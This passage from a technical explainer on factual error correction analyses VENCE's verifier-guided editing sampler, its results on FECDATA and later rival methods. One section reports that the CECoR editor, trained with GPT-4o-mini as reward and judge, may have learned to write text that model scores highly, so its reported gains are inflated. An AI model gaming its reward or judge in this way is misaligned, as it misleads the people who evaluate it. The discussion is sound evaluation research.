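$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \mathcal{E}_{\text{LM}}(x) + \mathcal{E}_{\text{V}}(x) + \mathcal{E}_{\text{H}}(x)$$

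- $\mathcal{E}_{\text{LM}}(x) = -\sum_i \log P_{\text{MLM}}(w_i \mid x_{-i})$ measures fluency. BERT predicts each word $w_i$ from the rest of the sentence, $x_{-i}$, and the term is large if the actual words are unlikely.
- $\mathcal{E}_{\text{V}}(x) = -\log P_{\text{V}}(\text{SUPPORTED} \mid x, E)$ is the negative logarithm of the verifier's support score, given the evidence $E$.
- $\mathcal{E}_{\text{H}}(x) = \text{HammingDistance}(x, x^0)$ counts the words that differ from the original claim $x^0$.

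Adding energies amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a very bad score on one term can outweigh good scores on the others. Only the verifier term uses the evidence, so without it any fluent sentence close to the original would score well, whether or not it was true.

The design adapts *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022), which combined BERT's fluency score, a classifier for a desired quality such as positive sentiment, and a measure of distance from the original, each with an adjustable weight. In a task that reversed the sentiment of reviews, the version with more weight on the classifier changed an average of 2.84 words per sentence, and an independent classifier found the desired sentiment in 90.0% of outputs. With more weight on distance, the system changed an average of 1.83 words per sentence, and the share of outputs with the desired sentiment fell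 to 82.9%.

The paper's formula doesn't specify how the distance term counts insertions and deletions. Hamming distance normally compares sequences of equal length position by position, but VENCE can insert and delete words. Deleting "German" from "One True Thing is a German film" is one edit, but it also moves "film" to a new position. A strict comparison by position might count two differences, as many as changing "a German film" to "an American film". The counting method therefore affects how heavily the term penalizes a deletion.

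### Proposing an edit

Each step begins with the choice of a position $m$, an action $a$ and a new word or name. The probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$ is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

$$g(x' \mid x) = \underbrace{P_1(m \mid x)}_{\text{position}} \times \underbrace{P_2(a)}_{\text{action}} \times \underbrace{P_3(x' \mid x_{-m}, a)}_{\text{new word or name}}$$

The verifier determines $P_1$. A neural network represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and the gradient measures how strongly the verifier's energy term reacts to small changes in that vector. VENCE chooses a position with probability proportional to the length of the gradient:

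$$P_1(i \mid x) \propto \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{w}_i} \mathcal{E}_{\text{V}}(x) \rVert_2$$

Suppose the lengths for the German film claim are 0.3 for each word of the title, 0.1 for "is", 0.2 for "a", 2.4 for "German" and 0.4 for "film". They add up to 4, so VENCE picks "German" with probability 0.6. If it chose uniformly among the seven words, the probability would be about 0.14.

Choosing positions by gradient assumes that wrong words have larger gradients than correct ones. But a correct word can also affect the verdict, as with the maskers that Shah and colleagues and Thorne and Vlachos tried, so VENCE may choose a correct word to edit. Such mistakes do less harm in VENCE than in the maskers because VENCE changes one unit at a time and can reject the result. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, VENCE took noticeably more steps to reach good corrections when it chose positions at random.

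VENCE next chooses to insert, delete or replace, each with probability 1/3. For an insertion or replacement, a T5 model takes the evidence and the claim with a gap in it and proposes text for the gap. T5 learned to fill gaps from supported claims with randomly masked words.

### Separate proposals for words and names

Many errors involve names that are several words long. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the claim is "Will Smith starred in The Truman Show in 2006", and the evidence describes The Pursuit of Happyness. Replacing only "Truman" can't correct the claim. VENCE therefore runs a separate model that recognizes names, and if the chosen position falls within a name, it masks the whole name. The probability of choosing a name is the sum of the probabilities of its words, so in the invented example VENCE would pick the title "One True Thing" with probability 0.9/4, or about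 0.23.

Handling whole names complicates detailed balance, which requires every move to have a reverse. If VENCE could insert a four-word title in one step but had to delete it word by word, deletion would pass through fragments such as "starred in The Pursuit of" that insertion never produces. Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating single words and names as two kinds of unit, each with its own proposal distribution. Different prefixes in T5's input specify which kind to produce.

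For a single word, $P_3$ is T5's ordinary distribution over its vocabulary. For a name, VENCE collects every name in the evidence and the original claim and converts T5's preference for each into a probability. A replacement follows the kind of unit it replaces. An insertion could be either, so VENCE mixes the two distributions, as Chen and colleagues show in their slides:

$$P_3(x' \mid x_{-m}, \text{ins}) = \alpha P_3^{\text{tok}}(x' \mid x_{-m}, \text{ins}) + (1 - \alpha) P_3^{\text{ent}}(x' \mid x_{-m}, \text{ins})$$

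Here $\text{tok}$ stands for tokens (roughly, single words), $\text{ent}$ for names, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A deletion has only one possible result, so its $P_3$ is 1. To replace a name with an ordinary word, VENCE has to delete the name in one step and insert the word in another.

VENCE did much worse when restricted to one kind of unit. SARI was 55.0 with both kinds, but 24.7 with single words only and 21.8 with names only. The Keep scores of the restricted versions were 34.5 and 33.6, compared with 61.8 for the unchanged German film claim in the earlier example. The restricted versions must have removed many correct words, because an editor that only failed to find the right correction would have kept most of the claim. Chen and colleagues don't explain why this happened.

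### Accepting or rejecting an edit

VENCE then computes the energy of the proposed sentence and applies the acceptance rule. Suppose an edit raises the support score from 0.05 to 0.90, increases the distance from the original by 1 and raises the fluency energy by 0.5, which means the sentence is slightly less natural. Assume also that VENCE is as likely to propose the edit as its reverse, so the $g$ terms cancel.

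| Term | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | −ln 0.05 = 3.00 | −ln 0.90 = 0.11 | −2.89 |
| Distance | | | +1.00 |
| Fluency | | | +0.50 |
| Total | | | −1.39 |

The ratio is $e^{1.39}$, or about 4.0. Since this is more than 1, VENCE accepts the edit with certainty.

Suppose a weaker verifier gives the same good rewrite a support score of only 0.15. The verifier term falls by ln 3, or 1.10, while the other terms still add 1.5. The total energy rises by 0.40 and the ratio is $e^{-0.40}$, so VENCE accepts the edit with probability 0.67. It would reject this good correction about a third of the time, though it might propose the same edit again later.

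The support scores affect acceptance only through their ratio. In this example, acceptance is certain if the score rises at least 4.5-fold, such as from 0.05 to 0.23. A score of 0.5 can at most double, so the verifier has little influence once it rates a claim as more likely supported than not.

Real proposals are asymmetric, and the correction for this makes deletions harder to accept. Suppose deleting "German" raises the support score from 0.05 to 0.95 and adds 1 to the distance, with fluency unchanged. The energies alone give a ratio of 19 × 0.37, or about 7. But to reverse the deletion, T5 would have to insert "German" into a sentence about an American film. If it would do so with probability 0.01 and the other choices are equally likely in both directions, the ratio falls to 0.07. This makes VENCE somewhat less likely to fix an error by simply deleting it. The fluency term, however,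 favors deletions, because every extra word normally adds to the energy.

The paper adds the three terms without weights, but the command that runs Chen and colleagues' released code has three settings whose names suggest weights: 0.08 for fluency, 100 for the verifier and 8 for distance. If these settings multiply the terms, the verifier's term outweighs the other two. In the worked example, the edit would be certain to be accepted if the support score rose from 0.05 to just 0.054, so the weaker verifier's score of 0.15 would be more than enough. Most edits would then be decided by tiny differences in support, which the verifier isn't designed to measure.

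### Fifteen proposals for the German film

Chen and colleagues publish the history of one correction. Every proposal begins with "One True Thing is", so the table leaves those words out.

| Step | Proposal | Edit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a German film | | (original claim) |
| 1 | a film | delete "German" | accepted |
| 2 | film | delete "a" | rejected |
| 3 | a drama film | insert "drama" | accepted |
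| 4 | drama film | delete "a" | rejected |
| 5 | American drama film | replace "a" | accepted |
| 6 | an American drama film | insert "an" | accepted |
| 7 | an American film | delete "drama" | accepted |
| 8 | an American drama | replace "film" | rejected |
| 9 | an 1998 American film | insert "1998" | rejected |
| 10 | an American | delete "film" | rejected |
| 11 | an American drama film | insert "drama" | accepted |
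| 12 | an American drama | delete "film" | rejected |
| 13 | an American film | delete "drama" | rejected |
| 14 | a American drama film | replace "an" | rejected |
| 15 | an American film | delete "drama" | rejected |

The first step removes the error but also the film's country. VENCE restores the country four steps later, at step 5, when it accepts the ungrammatical "is American drama film" right after rejecting "is drama film". The evidence supports the content of both versions, so an ideal verifier would have scored them about equally. Perhaps the verifier gave the accepted version a higher score because it was closer to the evidence's wording, or perhaps VENCE accepted the edit by chance.

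Chance certainly played a part, because VENCE accepted the deletion of "drama" at step 7 but rejected the same deletion at steps 13 and 15. Under the acceptance rule, the probability of accepting this deletion must then be between 0 and 1. The reverse move, inserting "drama", has a ratio above 1, so VENCE was certain to accept it at step 11 once T5 had proposed it.

The sampler can't detect when it has finished. It reached the reference correction at step 7, then left it and didn't return. Chen and colleagues write that once a claim is nearly correct, VENCE won't accept an edit at a badly chosen position, but step 11 shows that it can still accept an unnecessary one. The addition is harmless here because the film is a drama.

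VENCE ranks all the sentences it accepted and outputs the best, so the result doesn't depend on where the sampler stops, and VENCE can still return the sentence from step 7. Chen and colleagues write in the main text that VENCE ranks by energy, but in the caption of their overview diagram they write that it selects the most supported sentence. The difference matters because ranking by support alone gives no reason to prefer "an American film" to "a film".

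VENCE runs for 20 steps in the main experiments. By contrast, Mireshghallah and colleagues made 8 to 15 passes over every word of a sentence, which would mean 56 to 105 proposals for a seven-word claim. Chen and colleagues say that VENCE converges after about 15 steps, meaning that its SARI score stops rising. A steady score doesn't show that VENCE visits sentences in the proportions the theory predicts. In practice, VENCE is a guided search with some randomness, and the final ranking determines the output.

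### Edits that need several changes at once

A sampler that makes one small edit at a time can get stuck when every route to a better sentence goes through a worse one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction*, give the example of turning "Paris is located in France" into the question "Which country is Paris located in?" One possible first step is to remove "is", but "Paris located in France" is ungrammatical and no closer to being a question. The acceptance ratio for this step was $5.93 \times 10^{-12}$, so a sampler would almost never accept it. Their method searches for combinations of several edits and proposes each combination as a single step.

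VENCE's whole-name edits solve a common case of this problem, but not every case. Even a direct change from "a German film" to "an American film" takes two single-word edits, with "a American film" or "an German film" in between. A claim with two factual errors could be harder. If the verifier gives a very low score until both errors are gone, fixing only one brings no reward but still adds to the distance.

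A large language model can instead propose rewriting the whole sentence. Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, prompted Flan-T5-XXL to do this at each step, for tasks such as making modern English sound Shakespearean. A sampler that changed one word at a time would have to accept "How art you?" on the way from "How are you?" to "How art thou?" In a test against exact samples, ten whole-sentence proposals came closer to the right distribution of energies than 130 single-word proposals.

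Flan-T5-XXL often returned the sentence unchanged, which slowed the sampler down. Forristal and colleagues compensated by changing one of the proposal probabilities in the acceptance ratio. This made the acceptance rule less exact, and they acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer strictly applies.

Later systems combine the accept-or-reject step with other kinds of proposals. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) keeps a response up to a random point, has the language model rewrite the rest, and uses a reward score to help decide whether to accept the result. It doesn't ask the model to refine its own answer, partly because even strong models often fail to locate their own errors. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) has a language model revise a hypothesis about some data, and accepts the revision according to how well it predicts the data compared with the old hypothesis. Its rule is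 simpler because it doesn't correct for edits that are more likely to be proposed than reversed, but it loses the usual convergence guarantee.

### Results on FECDATA

Chen and colleagues compared VENCE with earlier distantly supervised systems on the FECDATA test set, giving every system the same retrieved evidence. They also trained two editors, T5 and EdiT5, on the refuted training claims paired with their corrections. EdiT5 is a version of T5 that edits a sentence by tagging, reordering and inserting words.

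| System | Verifier | Keep | Delete | Add | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5MC, best of 20 | BERT-base | 66.2 | 64.3 | 17.1 | 49.2 |
| VENCE | BERT-base | 66.0 | 60.1 | 34.8 | 53.6 |
| VENCE | RoBERTa-large | 67.1 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 55.0 |
| T5 trained on pairs | none | 79.6 | 90.2 | 59.2 | 76.4 |
| EdiT5 trained on pairs | none | 81.8 | 93.0 | 63.4 | 79.4 |

The fairest comparison is with T5MC, best of 20, because it uses the same verifier and generates as many rewrites as VENCE takes steps. VENCE scores 4.4 points higher, entirely because it adds the right words about twice as often. The larger RoBERTa verifier adds another 1.4 points. The total improvement is 5.8 points in the paper's results table but 5.3 in its abstract. Chen and colleagues report a single score for each system, so it's unclear how much VENCE's results would vary between random runs.

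Human ratings show a larger advantage. Three students judged the corrections of 100 claims, with moderate agreement (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

| Share of corrections rated as (%) | VENCE | T5MC | T5MC-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 94.7 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Supported by the evidence | 84.0 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| Correcting the original error | 74.7 | 55.3 | 51.3 |

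With only 100 claims, the differences of about three points between VENCE and T5MC in grammar and support could easily be chance, but the 19-point difference in corrected errors is much less likely to be. VENCE's main advantage is therefore that its supported sentences more often address the original error. For the false claim "Aphrodite is unmarried", Chen and colleagues' slides show T5MC producing a sentence about Aphrodite and Adonis, and T5MC-V producing "Aphrodite had many lovers". Both are true, but only VENCE's "Aphrodite is married" corrects the claim. A verifier would accept all three, so VENCE's advantage probably comes from the small edits and the distance term.

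Chen and colleagues also removed terms from the energy while using the BERT verifier. The last column gives the average Hamming distance, their measure of how much VENCE changed the claims.

| Terms in the energy | SARI | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 41.2 | 3.42 |
| Distance | 25.3 | 2.08 |
| Fluency | 37.1 | 1.19 |
| Distance and fluency | 39.8 | 2.10 |
| Verifier and fluency | 49.7 | 2.36 |
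| Verifier and distance | 45.0 | 2.30 |
| All three | 53.6 | 2.21 |

The verifier term is the most important of the three energy terms, but it works well only in combination with the others. Removing it lowers the score by 13.8 points, compared with 8.6 for fluency and 3.9 for distance. But using the verifier term alone gives a score of only 41.2, below the 47.8 of T5MC without any verifier. It also leads to the most changes, since nothing in the energy then discourages rewriting the claim.

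The verifier probably still influenced the version without the verifier term. The experiment changed only the energy, so the verifier's gradients presumably still determined where to edit, and T5 still received the evidence when proposing words. The 13.8 points therefore measure only the part of the verifier's contribution that comes from using the support score to accept and rank edits.

The distance-only result is strange. The distance energy is lowest when the claim doesn't change, yet the average distance was 2.08, higher than with fluency alone. A short random run could drift from the original claim, but the final step should then rank the closest sentences first.

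Replacing retrieved passages with evidence selected by annotators raised VENCE's SARI only from 53.6 to 54.5, and T5MC gained similarly little. Chen and colleagues conclude that future work should focus on correction rather than retrieval. The small gains may be specific to FECDATA, where claims usually name the subject of the Wikipedia page that contains the evidence. More surprisingly, VENCE's Add score didn't improve (34.8 with retrieved evidence and 34.6 with selected evidence), although one would expect better evidence to help most with finding the right words.

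The largest gap in the results is between VENCE and the editors trained on pairs. Even with the RoBERTa verifier, VENCE is 21.4 points behind T5 and 24.4 behind EdiT5. It closes about a fifth of the gap between the best earlier distantly supervised system and T5. Its biggest shortfall is in Delete, where T5 leads by 28.3 points, so VENCE still removes many words that belong in the correction. Some of the trained editors' advantage may come from learning how FEVER's annotators typically altered claims, which wouldn't help with errors from other sources.

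## How does verifier-guided editing compare with direct rewriting by a language model?

Editors trained on human-made pairs of false and corrected claims beat VENCE by roughly 20 SARI points. Such pairs are scarce, but a program can create them by making true claims false, and an editor can then learn to reverse the changes. A simpler method is to give a general language model the claim and the evidence and ask for a correction. Either way, the editor writes the correction in one pass, and no verifier checks individual edits. Both methods have higher published SARI scores than VENCE on FECDATA, but the margins depend partly on quirks of the metric.

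### Learning to undo artificial errors

He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors*, introduced LIFE, which trains one T5 model to make claims false and a second to make them true again:

1. LIFE takes false claims and masks the words that don't occur in the evidence. The first model, the corruptor, learns to restore the false claims. The masked words often contain the error, so the corruptor learns to write errors.
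2. The corruptor then receives true claims with 30% of the words masked at random. From "The Second Punic War ended in 201 BC", it produced versions ending in "218 BC" and "201 AD".
3. LIFE discards a new claim if it is identical to the original or differs too much in spelling. It also discards the claim if a verifier gives the NOTENOUGHINFO label a probability above 0.2, since the claim has then probably drifted off the topic.
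4. The second model, the corrector, learns to turn the remaining false claims back into the true ones, using the evidence.

The verifier only filters training data here, and it contributes little. Without it, LIFE's SARI score falls from 65.6 to 65.1.

In *PivotFEC*, He, Jin and colleagues (2023) showed ChatGPT eight examples and had it write the false claims used to train an editor. They argue that making a true claim false is easier than correcting a false one. To correct "The 2013 NBA draft was held in Pennsylvania", a model has to find the error and supply "New York", but it can make the true version false by changing the city, changing the year or inserting "not". The editor reached its best score with 2,000 pairs, whereas one trained on FECDATA's human-made pairs was still improving after using all of them.

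The two papers share a lead author and most of their baselines. The table combines their results, with VENCE's scores copied from Chen and colleagues. The last column gives the share of 50 outputs in which raters judged that the error had been corrected.

| System | Keep | Delete | Add | SARI | Error corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VENCE (RoBERTa verifier) | 67.1 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 55.0 | |
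| T5 trained on eight pairs | 61.8 | 85.2 | 8.7 | 51.9 | 5.3 |
| T5 trained on randomly swapped names | 68.0 | 94.6 | 16.6 | 59.7 | |
| ChatGPT with eight examples | 72.1 | 75.9 | 27.3 | 58.4 | 42.0 |
| LIFE | 75.2 | 91.9 | 29.7 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| PivotFEC | 76.5 | 92.6 | 29.8 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| T5 trained on all human-made pairs | 85.4 | 88.9 | 48.4 | 74.2 | 86.7 |

LIFE beats VENCE by 10.6 SARI points, almost entirely because of its higher Delete score. VENCE's Add score, which measures how well a system adds the right words, is higher than that of any system except the T5 trained on all human-made pairs. Even a model trained on data made by simply swapping names for random ones of the same type beats VENCE on SARI, though its Add score is less than half of VENCE's.

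The scoring code probably accounts for some of this. LIFE and PivotFEC used Hugging Face's version of SARI, which gives a full Delete score when an editor removes nothing. The T5 trained on eight pairs benefits most. It scores 51.9, although it returns false claims unchanged in the published examples and raters found that it corrected 5.3% of errors. If VENCE's published scores come from the original code, the comparison is unfair to VENCE. The T5 trained on all pairs scores about the same in both sets of experiments (76.4 and 74.2), which doesn't settle whether they used the same code, because the convention hardly affects an editor that nearly always changes something.

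Human ratings don't show which method corrects errors better either, because nobody rated VENCE and LIFE side by side. Chen and colleagues' raters found the error corrected in 74.7% of VENCE's outputs. LIFE's figure was 58.7%, but it came from different raters judging different claims.

Raters found 90.0% of ChatGPT's rewrites supported by the evidence but only 42.0% of the errors corrected, because ChatGPT tended to copy from the evidence instead of fixing the claim. For "The Hunger Games are based on a play", it wrote that The Hunger Games is a trilogy of young adult dystopian novels. A verifier would accept this sentence, so adding a verifier wouldn't solve the problem. When annotators selected the evidence, ChatGPT's SARI score rose from 58.4 to 66.8, and PivotFEC's lead over it shrank from 7.9 points to 4.1.

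Artificial errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, GPT-5.4 had to find the wrong words in 147 passages that newspapers later corrected. Its F1 score was 16.9%, whereas the best score on errors that the researchers inserted was 52%. The test didn't cover correcting errors, but an editor trained only on inserted errors could show a similar drop on real ones.

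### Why unchanged claims score well

CECoR, a system by Zhu and colleagues, extends error injection to claims that combine several facts. A language model turns a true claim into a short program of questions to answer, statements to verify and a conclusion to draw. It then introduces an error into one step, for example by substituting a wrong answer, and turns the program back into a sentence. A filter keeps the new claim only if it is fluent, still requires at least two steps of reasoning and contradicts the evidence.

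After learning from these pairs, the editor is trained by reinforcement learning on false claims that have no reference correction. Its reward adds scores for support by the evidence, similarity to the original claim and fluency, the same three components as VENCE's energy. CECoR therefore still relies on a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, but only during training.

Zhu and colleagues tested CECoR on FECDATA and reran VENCE and LIFE for comparison. They report SARI and a correctness score from 0 to 1 that GPT-4o-mini gave the rewrites. The CECoR rows are for a 3-billion-parameter editor based on Llama 3.

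| System | Keep | Delete | Add | SARI | GPT-4o-mini's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim left unchanged | 63.9 | 100 | 4.5 | 56.1 | 0.10 |
| VENCE | 63.5 | 84.0 | 6.0 | 51.2 | 0.20 |
| LIFE | 71.8 | 85.9 | 26.3 | 61.4 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini with eight examples | 83.4 | 87.1 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 0.84 |
| CECoR before reinforcement learning | 84.0 | 87.1 | 46.9 | 72.7 | 0.49 |
| CECoR after reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 77.8 | 17.4 | 55.8 | 0.94 |

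A program that copies its input scores 56.1 on SARI, higher than both VENCE and the CECoR editor that GPT-4o-mini scored highest. This is because Hugging Face's convention gives the copying program 100 for Delete. With the original code, it would score a little over 20. This version of SARI therefore penalises an editor more for trying and failing than for doing nothing. The Add score is a better guide here because copying earns almost nothing on it.

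VENCE's row may be particularly unreliable, because its Add score is 6.0, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 34.8 with retrieved evidence and 34.6 with selected evidence. The scoring code can't explain the drop, because Hugging Face's convention can only raise Add. The drop might come from a difference in how VENCE ran. Zhu and colleagues describe VENCE as editing until the claim is supported or it reaches a limit, whereas Chen and colleagues ran 20 steps and then ranked the results. In the German film example, stopping at the first supported sentence would have returned "One True Thing is a film", which adds no words.

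The reruns show other signs of trouble. LIFE scored 61.4, compared with 70.7 in its own paper with selected evidence. VENCE's SARI and ROUGE scores on another dataset, FEVEROUS, match its scores in a separate experiment on FECDATA to the second decimal place, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The score of 0.20 reflects GPT-4o-mini's judgment of this rerun, which may have been much weaker than the published system.

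### When one model is both guide and judge

Reinforcement learning raised the score GPT-4o-mini gave CECoR from 0.49 to 0.94, while CECoR's SARI score fell by 17 points and its Add score by 30. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drops to good corrections that differ in wording from the reference. This is possible, because SARI penalises even accurate extra detail. But the editor may also have learned to write text that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, since GPT-4o-mini helped create the training data, supplied the reward and judged the results.

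Zhu and colleagues used no other model to judge the FECDATA corrections. For HOVER and FEVEROUS, two datasets of more complex claims, they also used DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Neither model had guided the training.

| System | HOVER: GPT-4o-mini | HOVER: DeepSeek | HOVER: Gemini | FEVEROUS: GPT-4o-mini | FEVEROUS: DeepSeek | FEVEROUS: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim left unchanged | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
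| VENCE | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| LIFE | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini without examples | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| CECoR before reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CECoR after reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

On HOVER, reinforcement learning improved CECoR by 0.38 when scored by GPT-4o-mini, but by 0.21 when scored by DeepSeek and 0.12 when scored by Gemini. For a smaller CECoR editor with 1 billion parameters, the corresponding changes were +0.28, +0.07 and −0.02. The training probably did improve the larger editor's corrections, but by much less than the gain measured with GPT-4o-mini, which guided the training.

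CECoR outscored the prompted GPT-4o-mini only when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. DeepSeek scored them equally on HOVER and scored the prompted model slightly higher on FEVEROUS, and Gemini scored the prompted model higher on both. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge on FECDATA, so the 0.94 there is probably inflated too.

The three judges agree on the larger differences, rating the prompted model far above VENCE and LIFE, and VENCE about as low as unchanged claims. On HOVER, however, unchanged claims get a SARI score of 63.0, higher than GPT-4o-mini, which scores between 52.2 and 58.6 depending on the number of examples. Correcting most false claims is surely better than copying them, so SARI in this form is a poor way to compare VENCE with a capable language model. Model judges have problems too, and can disagree widely about repaired answers.

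### Can a model check its own work?

A general model can also act as its own verifier by criticising its draft and then revising it. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, the value of such a revision depends on whether the second pass has information that the first lacked.

*Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) varied the source of the information used for corrections while keeping the model the same. GPT-4o-mini corrected 819 news summaries, many of which contained deliberate errors, using either RARR or a similar question-and-answer method called Chain-of-Verification (CoVe). The answers came from the model's memory, a search engine or the original article. An NLI model then estimated how likely each edited summary was to contradict a correct one.

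| Source of the answers | CoVe: average contradiction score (%) | RARR: average contradiction score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 42 | 40 |
| Google search snippets | 34 | 32 |
| The original article | 18 | 19 |

Correcting from the article more than halved the contradictions. Search results were less reliable. With DuckDuckGo, the scores were 41 and 40, almost the same as from memory. When a language model separately rated factuality, RARR's corrections from memory scored 62, slightly above those from any search engine (49 to 60) but below those from the article (67). The study used NLI only for scoring, so it doesn't show whether a separate verifier would have helped GPT-4o-mini.

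In factual error correction, the editor usually has the evidence already, so a verifier given the same text adds no new information. It can still help if it makes different mistakes from the editor. Several studies suggest that this difference matters, although they test question answering, not editing.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. They estimated how much accuracy would improve if a model kept answering until a verifier accepted the answer. Self-checking gave the smallest improvement, and verifiers from other model families gave the largest. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The gains from self-checking may be small because newer models already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me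 check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

General leniency doesn't fully explain why models accept their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers from all six to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each answer. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

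Some models check their own answers much better than others. *PROVE* (2026), also on medical images, measured how often a check ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 when checking its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs. Using GPT-5.4 to check every model's answers raised the overall score from 0.73 to 0.82, but much of that gain may come from replacing weak verifiers with a strong one. Still, every model tested as a verifier did worst on its own answers.

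Self-checking can still work when the second pass has a narrower task. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a model can catch its own earlier errors because it can compare several drafts, notice where they disagree, and look up the disputed point in a source. By contrast, repeatedly asking a model whether a finished answer is right helps less each time. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), self-checking fixed more answers than it broke, but with each round the models became worse at recognising the correct answers still under review.

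### Correction with and without an outside verifier

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct comparisons in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*. Llama 3.1 8B wrote discharge instructions from hospital notes and then revised them, either by itself or with the help of a detector that flagged unsupported content. Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each text counted the errors.

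| Method | Unsupported or contradicted statements | Relevance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 29 | 3.23 |
| Self-revision | 31 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCAT, which matches medical terms | 25 | 4.13 |
| Revision with a detector prompted with clinical error categories | 22 | 3.95 |

Self-revision made the texts more relevant but no more accurate, while both detectors reduced errors. This is encouraging for outside verifiers, but the counts are so small that a difference of nine errors could easily be chance.

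*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explanations of answers. Having a model rewrite explanations to make errors easier to spot helped with mathematics, but not consistently with factual questions. Factual errors became detectable after Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. Claude was chosen as a strong fact checker, so the benefit may come as much from its greater knowledge as from its independence.

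A separate verifier may be most useful for deciding when to leave a text alone. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of professional writing in Chinese, found that language models asked to correct a passage tend to flag errors that aren't there, most often in passages with no errors at all.

In *FactCorrector*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) tested whether their system preserves the meaning of text that is already correct, using 100 true claims. The system splits a text into single claims, retrieves passages for each, and uses entailment and contradiction to estimate which claims are true. A language model then revises the text using this feedback. DeepSeek judged whether each revision kept the original meaning.

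| Method | Mixtral 8x22B (% preserved) | Llama 3.3 70B (% preserved) | Granite 4.0 (% preserved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from memory | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| Correction with retrieved passages only | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| FactCorrector | 87 | 60 | 78 |

The differences are very large, although some of the altered claims may only have gained extra detail. Retrieved passages alone made the results worse, so the benefit seems to come from checking individual claims against them. However, FactCorrector isn't a clean test of using a separate model for checking, because the same language model ran the checks and wrote the revision.

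On a set of long answers that contained errors, FactCorrector raised the share of supported claims by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.17 for correction from memory. The tool that guided its corrections also scored them, the same problem as with CECoR. In a small user study of 30 answers, participants judged that it corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones.

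Mask-to-Correct, by Santra and colleagues, is the system most like VENCE with a newer editor. It masks suspect phrases in a claim, has a language model fill the gaps using retrieved evidence, and ranks the results as ZeroFEC does, by DocNLI's entailment score and word overlap. With Qwen2.5 32B as the editor, it scored 50.4 SARI on FECDATA, compared with 46.9 when Qwen was given only the claim and the evidence. With Llama 2 70B, it scored 49.2, compared with 41.7. The masking and the larger number of candidates could explain some of these gains, so they don't measure the verifier's contribution. Having the language model check each claim first, and correcting only those it labelled wrong, lowered Mask-to-Correct's scores slightly, to 49.8 with Qwen and 48.2 with Llama.

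Mask-to-Correct also inherits its verifier's mistakes. DocNLI wrongly gave the false claim "The Giver is a TV show" an entailment score of 0.975, close to the 0.997 it gave the correction "The Giver is a film". The system also counts word overlap with the original claim, and the original matched itself perfectly, so the system kept the false claim.

None of these studies repeats VENCE's design with a current model. Santra and colleagues lacked the resources to try GPT-4 or Claude, and their system chooses among finished rewrites instead of accepting or rejecting one small edit at a time. A proper test would have one strong model edit the same claims with the same evidence twice, once deciding for itself which edits to keep and once leaving that decision to a separate verifier. People would then rate the results.

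## Why does verifier quality limit correction?

An editor can propose any number of rewrites, but the system keeps only what the verifier accepts, and verifiers make mistakes. After a false rejection, where the verifier rejects a rewrite that the evidence supports, the editor can try again and may well propose another good one. More tries don't fix a false acceptance, where the verifier accepts a rewrite that the evidence doesn't support, because the system has no signal that the sentence is wrong.

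### The precision ceiling

Suppose an editor produces 1,000 rewrites, of which 300 are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 240 correct rewrites and 140 wrong ones, so 63% of the accepted rewrites are correct. With 10,000 rewrites at the same rates, the share would still be 63%.

In general, if a share $p$ of the rewrites is correct, and the verifier accepts correct rewrites at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, the share of accepted rewrites that are correct is

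$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

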